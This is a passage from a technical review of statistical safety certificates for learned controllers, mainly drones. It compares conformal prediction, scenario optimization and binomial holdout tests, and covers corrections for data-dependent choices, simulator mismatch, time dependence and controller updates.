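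The conformal argument works in general if the engineer fixes ε and β first. As in split calibration, these determine the number r of scores that may lie above the threshold q, and the constraint value g serves as the score. If q ≤ 0, every failing flight has a score above q, so V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β. The condition q ≤ 0 holds exactly when at most r test flights failed. With N = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, r is 4, which gives the same test as before. Vincent and colleagues describe both ways of testing a chance constraint and note that they are equivalent.

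The smallest ε that passes depends on k, so reporting it needs justification. Searching over many values would normally require a correction, but none is needed here because V is fixed and the tests are nested, meaning that a sample that passes at one tolerance also passes at every larger one. If the reported limit is below V, the sample also passes at every tolerance between that limit and V. The probability of reporting a limit below V is therefore no greater than the probability of passing at a tolerance just below V, which is at most β.

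Coppola and Mazo are right that Lin and Bansal's derivation is invalid, but they go too far in concluding that conformal prediction is unsuitable for this task. They allow that a different formulation might work, and fixing ε before the test gives one that does. But for a frozen controller this formulation has no advantage over counting failures, so their advice to use the standard binomial methods is sound.

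### The price of a union bound

Dietrich and colleagues accept the objection and repair the conformal argument differently. They require the guarantee to hold for every possible count from 0 to N at once, so they allot each count β/(N + 1) of the permitted error. The engineer may then use whatever count k the test produces.

They compared the two bounds on reachable sets for the Duffing oscillator, averaging over 50 trials at β = 10⁻⁹:

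| Test samples | Holdout bound | Conformal bound after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

The correction looks mild because β is so small. At 95% confidence, five failures in 1,500 flights give a holdout bound of 0.70% and a corrected bound of 1.39%, about twice as high.

The two bounds also refer to slightly different sets. Dietrich and colleagues' conformal procedure moves the boundary inward to the worst sampled state that was still inside the original set. Because the new set depends on the data, its bound needs some correction. For the original set, the nested tests above give the holdout bound without any correction, so conformal reasoning does not require the extra half a percentage point at 1,500 samples.

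None of the criticized authors seems to have published a reply. In May 2025, three months after Coppola and Mazo's note, *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) still relied on Lin and Bansal's conformal guarantee for its learned safe sets. The note appeared as a poster at ICML 2026 with the same abstract.

### Choosing the safe set on the test data

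Engineers often use the test results to choose what they certify, which is a more serious problem than the derivation. Lin and Bansal computed the bound for many levels of the learned value and then selected one that met their target. Chilakamarri and colleagues also calculated the level from the data. The Clopper–Pearson proof requires V to be fixed before the test, but here the set depends on the test results, so V does too.

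Suppose the engineer considers ten candidate sets of starting states for the drone, flies 200 test flights from each, and keeps a set that had no failures. For a single set chosen in advance, zero failures in 200 flights would give an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure probability at 95% confidence. If the true failure probability is 2% in every set, a given set has no failures with probability 1.8%, but at least one of the ten has none with probability 16%. The engineer would then wrongly claim the 1.5% limit 16% of the time, about three times the 5% error rate that the stated confidence allows.

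Choosing among controllers has the same effect. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical policies, each tested on its own rollouts. The policy with the lowest bound is no better than the others and has merely had the luckiest test. They prove that the lowest of m independent bounds, each with confidence 1 − β, holds with probability at least (1 − β)ᵐ, and that in the worst case the probability is no higher. To restore the intended confidence, the engineer computes each bound with

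$$\bar\beta=1-(1-\beta)^{1/m}$$

in place of β. If all the policies face the same simulated conditions, their tests are no longer independent, and β/m is the safe choice. Vincent and colleagues tried the correction on a simulated robot hand turning an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They compared 20 plans with 30 rollouts each, at β = 0.2, and bounded the 70th percentile of the cost. Over 500 repetitions, the corrected bound held at least 80% of the time and the uncorrected one did not.

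The correction raises the limit for the ten drone sets from 1.5% to 2.6%. It hardly matters for Lin and Bansal's case studies, because β was 10⁻¹⁶. Even if they had searched a fixed list of 1,000 levels, the total chance of error would be at most 10⁻¹³. But if the set with 731 failures was the best of ten candidates, the correction would reduce its 90% confidence to zero, because the ten 0.1 chances of error add up to 1.

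Another remedy is to choose the set on one batch and test it on the next. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, do this during a simulated drone race. Their method starts with a ball of states near the edge of an already certified region and simulates the learned policy from N random states in the ball. If any of them fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude the failures and draws a new batch. It returns the first ball whose batch has no failures. Smith and colleagues treat only the last round as verification and the earlier ones as construction. They leave a certificate for the whole procedure to future work, but a union bound gives a simple one. Each ball is fixed before its batch is drawn, so each round wrongly accepts a bad ball with probability at most β. With at most M rounds, the procedure returns a bad ball with probability at most Mβ.

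### A valid way to choose the level from the test

The engineer can also choose the level and certify it with a single batch, by making the level itself the conformal threshold. Let v̂(x) be the learned value of a starting state x, and draw N starting states from the whole operating region instead of from a candidate safe set. Give each rollout the score

$$S_i=\begin{cases}\hat v(x_i) & \text{if the rollout from } x_i \text{ fails,}\\ -\infty & \text{if it succeeds.}\end{cases}$$

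A high score now means that the network was confident about a state from which the drone failed. The engineer fixes r before the flights, takes the (r + 1)-th largest score as the threshold q, and declares the states with v̂(x) > q safe. Many scores tie at minus infinity, but ties only make the guarantee more conservative. With confidence 1 − β,

$$P\{\hat v(x)>q\ \text{ and the rollout from } x \text{ fails}\}\le\varepsilon,$$

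where ε solves the binomial sum up to r. This is the same number that a holdout test would give for r failures in N flights, so choosing the level costs nothing extra, provided r doesn't depend on the results.

With N = 1,000, r = 4 and β = 0.05, ε is 0.91%. The engineer sets the level to the fifth-largest learned value among the starting states from which the drone failed. If the drone failed on fewer than five flights, the level is minus infinity and the whole region counts as safe.

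The probability in this guarantee is the chance that a start drawn from the whole region lies in the declared safe set and leads to a failure. Lin and Bansal instead bound the chance of failure among starts inside the set. To convert the first bound into the second, the engineer divides it by the share of starts that the set contains. If the set contains 60% of starts, the failure probability inside it is at most 0.91%/0.6, or about 1.5%. If it contains only 5%, the bound is about 18%, which is nearly useless. The engineer can bound the share from below without any flights by evaluating the network on a million new random states and computing a lower confidence limit, with a small part of β set aside for it.

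Which of the two probabilities to use depends on how the drone will operate. If it takes off from random places and hands control to a backup whenever v̂(x) ≤ q, the first probability directly bounds how often the learned controller causes a failure. Operators need the second if they will only start the drone inside the safe set. When that set is small, it is better to keep the level and fly a new holdout test with starts drawn from inside the set.

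## From calibrated error bounds to a safety claim for the closed loop

Many flights with an error above the calibrated margin end safely, and a controller can turn a run of smaller errors into a large deviation. To base a safety claim on the margin, the engineer has to prove that no sequence of errors within it can make the drone unsafe.

### Errors within the margin cannot cause a near miss

Suppose the drone flies down a corridor whose walls are 50 cm from the center line, and the required clearance is still 20 cm. Ten times a second, for ten seconds, the controller makes a correction that should halve the drone's sideways deviation s. In practice,

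$$s_{t+1}=\tfrac12 s_t+e_t,\qquad t=0,\dots,99 .$$

The error e_t collects everything the prediction leaves out, including gusts, sensor noise and the mistakes of the neural networks. The safety claim then takes three steps:

1. Calibrate. The score of a flight is its largest |e_t|. With 999 held-out flights, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the threshold q is the 965th score. Suppose it is 15 cm.
2. Verify. If the drone starts within 30 cm of the center line and no error exceeds 15 cm, its deviation after the next correction is at most ½ × 30 + 15 = 30 cm. The same calculation applies to every later correction, so the drone stays at least 20 cm from both walls.
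3. Combine. A near miss can happen only on a flight with an error above 15 cm, and therefore

$$P(\text{near miss})\;\le\;P\big(\max_t|e_t|>q\big)=V\;\le\;0.05$$

with 99% confidence.

The verification step covers every error sequence within the margin, however unlikely, so it involves no probability and doesn't depend on how errors at different times are related. This also makes the claim conservative, because the drone gets close to 30 cm from the center line only if it starts there or if several errors in a row, all close to the margin's limit, push it the same way.

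The engineer should use a PAC guarantee here, because they make the safety claim only when verification succeeds. Suppose the engineer calibrates on 19 flights at α = 0.05, using the largest score as the threshold, and the true chance of an error above 15 cm is 10% per flight. The threshold is 15 cm or less in 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, of calibrations. Only these calibrations pass verification, and in all of them V is at least 10%. The marginal guarantee of 5% is still correct, but it averages over all calibrations, including those the engineer would have rejected. With a PAC guarantee, V exceeds ε in at most a fraction β of all calibrations, so at most a fraction β are both accepted and have V above ε.

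For one fixed controller in one corridor, counting failures in a holdout test is simpler than bounding the errors first, and it usually gives a smaller upper bound on the risk. Bounding the errors is useful when one margin has to serve several requirements or corridors, provided the errors keep the same distribution. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) compute sets of states from which a vehicle can still reach its target safely, train a network to steer through those sets, and then certify its tracking performance with conformal prediction.

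### One score for the whole flight

A flight is safe only if all 100 errors stay within the margin. The engineer could calibrate a separate margin for each correction, each with a 5% chance of failing. If the errors were independent, only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of flights would then stay within all 100 margins. The earlier calibration example avoids this problem by using the largest error in each flight as the score.

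The alternatives to a single score need far more data. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, with no discards, a single score requires 90 flights and a scenario program with 100 margins requires 2,482, as calculated earlier. Certifying the margins one at a time and adding up the risks requires 18,417 flights, because each margin must be certified at ε = 0.0005 and β = 0.0001.

In controller design, *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems* (Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) also defines the score over entire error trajectories. This makes it possible to handle joint chance constraints, which require several conditions to hold together.

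The drawback of using the maximum error is that the worst moment of a flight sets the margin for the whole flight. Scaling the errors by their typical size, as described for split calibration, lets the margin vary over the flight.

### A single margin or a shaped error set

Verification can amplify an unnecessarily wide margin. In the corridor, with a margin of q, the deviation can grow to 2q, so every extra centimeter of margin uses up two centimeters of room on each side. If the controller removed only a tenth of the deviation at each correction, every extra centimeter of margin would use up ten centimeters of room on each side.

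Suppose a draft pushes the drone to the right, and the errors range from 5 cm to the left to 15 cm to the right. A conformal threshold on |e_t| does not account for direction, so it allows 15 cm both ways. A scenario program with two variables, one margin for each side, can find the interval from −5 to 15 cm. Verification shows that the drone stays between 10 cm left and 30 cm right of the center line, a range of 40 cm instead of 60. If the engineer moves the planned path 10 cm to the left, the drone can use a corridor 80 cm wide instead of 100.

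The second variable only slightly reduces the number of flights that can be excluded. With 999 flights and the same ε and β, the program can discard 32 flights, while the conformal threshold can leave 34 scores above it. Lützow and colleagues' ConfID shapes the uncertainty of a whole dynamics model in this way. On their quadrotor, a conformally rescaled box of prediction errors gave output sets about 30% larger per output than ConfID's. With dozens of parameters, as shown earlier, it is better to learn the shape from other flights and calibrate only its size.

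### Adding up separate certificates

Sometimes the certificates come separately, for instance one for the drone's camera and one for its dynamics model. Calafiore gives a simple rule for combining them. If certificate j guarantees V_j ≤ ε_j with confidence 1 − β_j, then

$$P\Big\{V_{\text{any}}\le\sum_j\varepsilon_j\Big\}\ge1-\sum_j\beta_j ,$$

where V_any is the probability that a fresh scenario violates at least one of the bounds. The proof uses the union bound twice. The probability that some certificate is wrong is at most the sum of the β_j. If they are all correct, a fresh scenario violates one of the bounds with probability at most the sum of the ε_j. Neither step needs independence, so the engineer can calibrate every bound on the same flights.

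Knowing that the errors are independent would lower the combined bound only slightly. If each of four error bounds has a failure probability of at most 5.5%, adding the four limits the chance that any of them fails to 22%. Multiplying the success probabilities instead, which requires independence, limits it to 20.3%.

Calafiore demonstrated the rule on a system with one state, one input and random noise. A linear model predicted its output four steps ahead, and 120 calibration runs gave a separate margin for each step. He compared three ways of dividing a total tolerance of 22%, all with six scores above the thresholds in total:

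| Allocation | Scores above threshold, steps 1 to 4 | Tolerances ε_j | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 92.6% |
| Uniform | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 5.5% each | 91.0% |
| Decreasing | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 92.6% |

Averaged over 1,000 repetitions, the probability that a new run left the four-step tube was about 6% under every allocation. The certified 22% is much higher, partly because each of the four PAC bounds includes its own safety margin and partly because a run that leaves the tube at one step often leaves it at others.

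He then used the margins in a planning problem. Starting from an output of 0.1, a controller had to choose the largest constant input u between 0 and 1 that kept the output below 0.7. To allow for prediction errors, it kept the predicted output at step k below 0.7 − q_k, which is called constraint tightening. The allocation made a considerable difference:

| Allocation | Average input | Average final output | Chance of exceeding 0.7 |
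|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 0.349 | 0.419 | 1.7% |
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.400 | 1.2% |
| Decreasing | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.25% |

A constant input raises the output gradually, so the limit matters most at the last step. Allowing more risk there makes the margin smaller and the input larger. Trying all three allocations and keeping the best lowers the guaranteed confidence to about 76%, because their shortfalls from full confidence add up.

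Calafiore also calibrated a single threshold on the largest error over the four steps, which gave a slightly tighter tube of uniform width. For a tolerance of 22% and 92.6% confidence, up to 19 of the 120 scores may exceed that threshold, whereas the separate thresholds allow six exceedances in total. Despite this difference, the tube is only slightly tighter because prediction errors accumulate, and a uniform tube must be wide enough for the fourth step from the start. Separate margins are therefore most useful when the engineer wants to decide where along the horizon to be cautious.

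### Perception errors that depend on the state

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) verifies vehicles that rely on a camera or a laser scanner. The dynamics and the controller are known, but there is no usable model of the sensor data, so the paper represents the perception network's output as the true value plus an error. The random quantity is the sequence of perception errors during a run from a random starting state. Conformal prediction bounds these errors, and the reachability tool Verisig computes sets that contain every state the vehicle can reach while the errors stay within the bounds.

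Their main observation is that perception errors often depend more on where the vehicle is than on the time, so they divide the state space into regions and give each its own threshold. A region's score is the largest error while a run is inside it. The regions' miscoverage levels add up to α = 0.05, so a run stays within all the thresholds with a marginal probability of at least 95%.

In their Mountain Car experiment, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from blurred images. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the thresholds and 2,000 to test them. Their baseline was a conformal method whose bounds vary with time instead of state:

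| Bounds | Total width of reachable sets | Test runs within bounds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Best time-based bounds | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

The rows for regions use equal levels α/M, where M is the number of regions. Using seven regions reduced the total width by about a fifth compared with the best baseline, but verification took five times as long. When a reachable set straddles two regions, Verisig has to follow a separate branch for each, and the branches multiply.

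The second experiment simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner using a laser scanner. Geng and colleagues proved that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls as long as its errors stay within the bounds for nine regions, compared with 19.99 cm for the best time-based bounds. In tests, 97.5% of runs stayed within the regional bounds, more than the required 95%, probably because adding up the regional risks is conservative.

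The reachability computation mattered much more. To limit the number of branches, Geng and colleagues merged similar ones into a larger set that contains them all. Allowing only 25 branches per step instead of 300 cut the computing time from 212 to 49 hours but lowered the proven distance from 20.95 to 8.99 cm, even though the error thresholds were identical in both runs. An engineer who gets a disappointing result should therefore check the reachability computation before collecting more calibration data.

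### A margin for nearby starting states

Smith and colleagues' drone race, described earlier for its locally certified balls, also has a global certificate based on scenario optimization. One drone must safely overtake another before a gate, and their joint state has twelve dimensions. The random quantity in this certificate is how far two trajectories drift apart when they start close together and use the same control inputs.

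The method samples 158 pairs of starting states and records the largest gap between paired trajectories at each time step. Each maximum solves a scenario program with one variable and serves as the bound on the gap at that step. Multiplying this bound by a limit on how quickly the safety function can change with the state gives the safety margin required along the first trajectory. If the first trajectory keeps this margin and reaches its target, the second also reaches it safely, unless a gap exceeds its bound. Because the second trajectory reuses the first one's inputs, this shows that safe inputs exist for the second starting state, but not that the learned controller would choose them.

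The certificate for the whole horizon is weaker than Smith and colleagues state. They certify the gap at each step with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, then use all the bounds together and still claim ε = 0.1. Calafiore's rule requires adding the tolerances, which gives 30 × 0.1 = 3 for their 30-step rollouts, a useless bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Treating the 30 bounds as one scenario program with 30 variables gives a much better bound on the violation probability, just under 30% with 158 pairs and the same β.

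The repair takes little computation because a simulator generates the pairs and the original certificate took less than a second to compute. By the square-root bound, 560 pairs are enough to restore the 10% level for the 30-variable program. If the engineer fixes the relative sizes of the 30 bounds beforehand and calibrates only one common factor, 66 pairs are enough.

Besides the global certificate, the system includes a model-based planner that takes control outside the certified regions. Across 500 simulated starts, this combination overtook the opponent safely more often than controllers with conventional safety filters did, a result that does not depend on the disputed tolerance.

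### Finite models of an unknown system

An engineer who has neither a dynamics model nor a formula for the controller can still build a finite model from observed runs. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023) do this in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* for systems whose only random element is the starting state.

Data-driven abstraction methods divide the state space into labeled cells and record the sequence of labels that each run passes through. Each observed sequence of ℓ consecutive labels becomes a state of a finite model, called an abstraction. One sequence can follow another if it begins with the other's last ℓ − 1 labels. If the corridor has cells L, M and R for left, middle and right, and ℓ = 3, then LMM can be followed by MML, MMM or MMR, provided the data contain those sequences. A model checker can examine every path through such a model. If it finds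 no unsafe path, a real run can be unsafe only if it contains a sequence of ℓ labels that is absent from the sample. Such a sequence plays the same role here as an error above q.

Coppola and colleagues use the non-convex scenario theorem to bound the probability of an unseen sequence. The bound depends on the complexity s, the smallest number of runs that together contain every observed sequence. For example, with N = 1,000 runs, β = 10⁻⁷ and s = 7, the bound is 3.58%. Any other scenario decision with the same N, β and s has the same bound.

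Sampling single transitions would be less useful. Transitions from the same run depend on one another, so the engineer would have to discard most of each run. The guarantee would also cover only one step, and extending it to longer runs would lower the guaranteed probability of safety with every step, eventually to zero.

Coppola and colleagues show that a guarantee for runs of unlimited length amounts to a guarantee that the sample contains every sequence with positive probability. No finite sample can establish this if some sequences may be arbitrarily rare. But if the engineer knows that every possible sequence has a probability above 3.58%, a bound of 3.58% means that the sample contains them all. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists a related limitation of the scenario approach: its guarantees remain probabilistic even when the system is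 deterministic.

In a 2024 paper, the same three researchers and Lars Lindemann applied both the scenario approach and conformal prediction to data-driven abstractions of unknown systems. The leave-one-out argument behind conformal prediction gives the average probability that a fresh run contains an unseen sequence. This happens only if the fresh run is the only one of all N + 1 runs with that sequence. If, on average, two of 1,001 runs contain a sequence found in no other run, this probability is 2/1,001, or 0.2%. It is a marginal guarantee, unlike the PAC bound of 3.58%.

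### Optimizing the input at every step

Scenario model predictive control (scenario MPC) uses sampled disturbances instead of a calibrated error margin. At every time step, the controller measures the current state, samples N possible disturbance sequences, and chooses the next few inputs so that the predicted trajectory is safe for all of them. It applies only the first input, then repeats the procedure with new samples. Calafiore and Fagiano applied scenario optimization to predictive control in 2013, and Schildbach, Fagiano, Frei and Morari published bounds on closed-loop constraint violations in 2014.

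The design variables are the inputs, so the scenario theorem applies directly if the problem is convex. Suppose the drone's controller plans its next five inputs, each a single sideways thrust, and samples 499 gust sequences. Then d = 5, and the probability of a violation at the next step is at most 5/500, or 1%. This bound holds for any current state, provided the optimization problem has a solution and the real gusts follow the distribution the controller samples from.

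Over a ten-second flight with 100 steps, the same guarantee allows one violation on average. That can be acceptable when violations are harmless, such as a building getting slightly too warm, but one violation may end a drone's flight. Because the controller draws new samples at each step, the 1% limit holds whatever happened earlier in the flight. The chance of completing all 100 steps without a violation is therefore at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

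To guarantee 95% safety for the whole flight, scenario MPC would need about 9,750 samples at every step and have to solve the resulting problem ten times a second. The calibrated margin in the corridor limits the risk for the entire flight to 5% using 999 flights recorded in advance, and needs no sampling during flight. However, scenario MPC can react to the current state and doesn't have to protect against every error sequence within a fixed margin, so it may find a way through a narrow gap where the worst-case verification fails.

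## What the guarantees assume about the data

Conformal prediction and scenario optimization both require the sampled scenarios to come from the same distribution P as the scenarios the system meets in use. Lindemann and colleagues praise conformal prediction for requiring no assumptions about the learned model or the distribution of the data, but "distribution-free" means only that the engineer need not know P.

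### A simulator that differs from the real drone

Suppose the engineer flies all N scenarios in a simulator. Let η be the total variation distance between the simulated and the real distribution, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. A violation is one such event, so it is at most η more likely in reality than in the simulator. To certify ε for the real drone, the engineer has to certify ε − η in the simulator:

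$$\sum_{i=0}^{r+d-1}\binom{N}{i}(\varepsilon-\eta)^i(1-\varepsilon+\eta)^{N-i}\le\beta .$$

With 999 calibration flights, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, a distance of η = 0.02 cuts the number of scores allowed above the threshold from 34 to 17. If η is as large as ε, no number of simulated flights is enough.

That can easily happen when ε is small. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, looked for one normal distribution to stand in for 25 others, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. The best one still differed from them by up to 0.24 in total variation distance, which rules out a 1% tolerance. They recommend bounding the likelihood ratio instead. If no event is more than M times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the engineer can replace ε with ε/M. In their example M was 2.05, so a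 1% tolerance in reality requires certifying 0.49% in the simulator. For the hovering circle, this would raise the number of flights from 1,649 to about 3,400.

M is finite only if the simulator can produce everything that happens in reality. For normal distributions with different means, the simulated distribution needs the larger standard deviation, so simulated gusts should vary more than the engineer expects real ones to. M also grows quickly with flight length. If the ratio can reach 1.05 for each gust, it can reach 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, for 100 independent gusts.

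Heinlein and colleagues tested the bound on a scenario MPC problem with two planned inputs, 1,000 samples and M = 4. The disturbance stayed constant over the prediction, so the ratio did not multiply across time steps. The average violation probability is at most 2/1,001, or about 0.2%, without a mismatch and about four times that with a mismatch. In 800 repetitions with the mismatched distribution, the observed violation probabilities were only slightly below the robust bound.

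Conformal calibration can use the same corrections. Cauchois, Gupta, Ali and Duchi developed a robust version that protects against every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. If the engineer knows the likelihood ratio w for each flight, and not just its upper limit, weighted conformal prediction is less conservative. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced it in 2019. The threshold is the smallest q for which

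$$\sum_{i:\,S_i\le q}w_i\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i+w_{N+1}\Big),$$

where w_{N+1} is the ratio for the new flight. The engineer must know this ratio before takeoff, so it can depend on the starting state or the weather forecast but not on the gusts that follow.

Known ratios are also useful in scenario optimization. If the engineer keeps each simulated flight with probability w/M, the remaining flights are independent draws from the real distribution, and all the earlier theorems apply to them. At M = 2.05, about 1,660 of 3,400 flights remain on average, which is roughly the number required for the hovering circle.

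The corrections for η and M are therefore the same in both methods, but a calibrated threshold has a practical advantage. It depends on the flights only through their scores, so η and M only need to compare two distributions of a single number. A scenario program searches over many designs, and the comparison has to hold for all of them. With either method, the engineer must justify η or M with evidence from outside the simulator. If that evidence consists of real flights, it may be simpler to calibrate on them directly, and 90 are enough for ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01.

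### Time steps that depend on one another

Suppose the engineer has one long flight with 1,000 recorded prediction errors and treats them as independent samples. With the largest error as the threshold, the binomial sum gives V ≤ 0.46% at 99% confidence. But if each gust lasts ten steps and the error barely changes during a gust, the flight contains only about 100 independent values, and the correct bound is about 4.5%.

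Marginal guarantees often weaken much less. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, simulated errors that each depended on the last few random shocks. Split calibration lost coverage roughly in proportion to t/N, where t is the number of steps over which errors remain dependent. For t = 20 and N = 1,000, this suggests a loss of around two percentage points. Earlier bounds on the loss, such as the one in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024), are of order √(t ln N / N), which is 37 percentage points for the same t and N, ignoring constants.

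Barber and Pananjady prove the sharper rate by deleting a gap of τ steps from the series and swapping the pieces on either side. Their "switch coefficient" is the total variation distance between the series with and without the swap, averaged over the possible positions. If the errors are stationary (their distribution doesn't change over time) and dependence lasts at most τ steps, the two pieces are independent and swapping them doesn't change the distribution of the series. The only loss then comes from the deleted scores, which can change the rank of the newest score by at most τ.

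This argument fails when dependence doesn't fade. If the wind is constant throughout a flight but differs between flights, ten thousand time steps from one flight give almost no information about the next. Even when dependence fades, the guarantee covers only one future time step, not a whole flight.

The safest repair is to record many separate flights and treat each one as a single scenario, as in the earlier examples. If only one trajectory is available, the engineer can keep widely spaced samples. *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this kind of blocking as an established technique in statistical learning. Let b(τ) be the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the past and the future after a gap of τ steps, and what it would be if they were independent. With m samples spaced this way,

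$$P\{V>\varepsilon\}\le\sum_{i=0}^{r+d-1}\binom{m}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{m-i}+(m-1)\,b(\tau).$$

The extra term bounds the change in the probability of any event that depends on the m samples, so it is the same for a scenario program and a conformal threshold. With either method, the engineer must find an upper bound on b(τ), which usually requires knowledge of the system.

### A controller that changes after calibration

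Designers often use a calibrated margin directly in a new controller, which then visits different states and makes different errors than the old one. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) give an example in which reusing the margin this way makes a safe system always fail.

A vehicle moves along a line and must keep its position x at or above zero. In the model, the vehicle's velocity equals the input u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u, which has the opposite sign. The vehicle starts between 0 and 1. During calibration the input is always −0.3, which moves the vehicle away from the boundary, and every run is safe. The 90% quantile of the largest model error over two seconds is 1.34.

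The engineer then uses 1.34 as the margin in a control barrier function, a rule that limits how quickly the vehicle may approach the boundary. The rule requires an input of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. In the model, this positive input moves the vehicle to safety, but in reality it drives the vehicle across the boundary. Every run becomes unsafe and has an error above the margin.

For less extreme models, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the margin in rounds. Suppose the current controller uses margin R, and new flights under it give a PAC threshold q. Suppose also that changing the margin to R′ raises the largest error from any given starting state by at most κ|R′ − R|. The threshold for the new controller is then valid if R′ = q + κ|R′ − R|, which gives, for κ < 1,

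$$R'=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q-\kappa R}{1-\kappa}, & q\ge R,\\[2mm]\dfrac{q+\kappa R}{1+\kappa}, & q<R.\end{cases}$$

With κ = 0.3 and a threshold of 15 cm, an old margin of 20 cm gives a new margin of 16.2 cm, and an old margin of 10 cm gives 17.1 cm. The new margin exceeds the threshold in both cases because any change to the controller could increase the errors.

They tested the method in a simulated maze with 17 circular obstacles, using 200 calibration runs per round and a target of 90% coverage. When the margin was calibrated only once, 66.8% of runs stayed within it. Recalibrating every round without the extra allowance gave 87.2%, and the full method gave 99.8%. The shift reduced coverage by more than a comparison with the 90% target suggests, because the threshold was the 198th of 200 scores, which would cover 98.5% of runs on average if the controller didn't change.

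All three methods kept every run safe, so the experiment shows that the error certificate can fail, but not that the failure causes collisions in this maze. Calibrating once worked well in another test on a pendulum. The method also depends on a valid κ. The theoretical value of κ grows exponentially with the length of the run, and the proof that the margins settle down requires κ < 1/3.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, propose a similar loop for scenario programs whose design x affects the distribution of scenarios. In each round, the engineer draws scenarios under the current design, solves the program and deploys the new design x′. The scenario theorem bounds the violation probability of x′ under the old distribution. If changing the design by a distance of one changes the probability of any relevant violation by at most L, the violation probability after deployment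 is at most

$$\varepsilon+L\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

with confidence 1 − β. The correction is the same kind as for a simulator, with L‖x′ − x‖ in place of η.

Zhu and Han also state that the designs converge to a solution of the chance-constrained problem if the sample grows slowly from round to round. This requires the scenario solution to approach the chance-constrained optimum as N grows, but it does not always do so. For example, the largest of N numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 tends to 1, while the limit that 5% of draws may exceed is 0.95. The bound after each deployment is valid even if the designs never converge.

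The simplest repair in either framework is to freeze the new controller and collect new data. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) takes this approach for power grids, where the controller influences which operating conditions occur. Weighted calibration would need a likelihood ratio that is unknown in this case. On several test grids, both fixed thresholds and thresholds that adapt over time exceeded the permitted violation rate as the load drifted.

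Scenario optimization and conformal calibration differ when a simulator can replay the same starting states and gusts under any controller. A scenario program or Pick-to-Learn can then compare many controllers on the same scenarios without causing a distribution shift, because the controller doesn't affect the starting states or gusts. However, a margin calibrated on prediction errors needs a correction or new data after every redesign, because those errors depend on the controller.

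### Regions that always fail

A 95% guarantee over random starting states can hold even if the drone always fails from one region. If that region is behind a pillar and contains 4% of starts, a pilot who always takes off there will crash every time. Similarly, a certificate can be correct even if the drone fails on every gusty flight.

Without further assumptions, a useful guarantee cannot hold at every starting state separately. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, restates a result that goes back to Vovk. If starting states have a continuous distribution and a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α at almost every state for every data distribution P, then its prediction set must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α at almost every state.

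A similar argument applies to pass/fail certificates. For any state from which the drone is safe, there could be a second drone that is identical except that it always crashes from a tiny region around that state. If the region contains one start in a million, 1,000 test flights miss it with probability 99.9%, in which case both drones produce the same results. A rule that rarely certifies the second drone at that state can therefore rarely certify the first. Scenario programs thus can't provide distribution-free certificates at single states either. An engineer can avoid this limit by assuming, for instance, that nearby starts lead to similar flights.

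One way to get guarantees for groups of states is to calibrate each region separately, as with the calm and gusty flights earlier. For ten separate regions with ε = 0.05 and total β = 0.01, each region needs 135 flights if its largest score is the threshold, or 1,350 in total. If one region contains only 1% of starts, random sampling needs about 13,500 flights to get 135 there, so it is better to start flights in that region deliberately.

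Duchi allows overlapping groups and fits all their thresholds together. For K groups, with high probability, the violation probability in a group that contains a share p of all starts exceeds α by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{p}\cdot\frac{K\ln N+t}{N}}+\frac{K\ln N+t}{pN},$$

where a larger t gives more confidence. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so an engineer can't use it to calculate a certificate. But it shows that the excess depends on pN, the expected number of flights in the group, and Duchi shows that no method of this type can do much better.

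Dividing V by a region's share of starts, as for the declared safe set earlier, gives a crude bound on the violation probability in that region without requiring a list of groups. If V ≤ 0.005, the violation probability is at most 5% in every region that contains at least a tenth of all starts. With one threshold and β = 0.01, this takes 919 flights, and the engineer can choose the region after the flights. The drawback is that all regions share a single, cautious threshold. The same division works for a scenario design, so neither method has an advantage here.

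### Judging a certificate after seeing the result

A claim about risk can also be conditional on the sample instead of the starting state, such as a claim about how risky designs with one support constraint are. Calafiore's examples showed that the observed number of support constraints alone does not support such a claim. Garatti and Campi (2023), in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, prove that this is true even for convex scenario programs.

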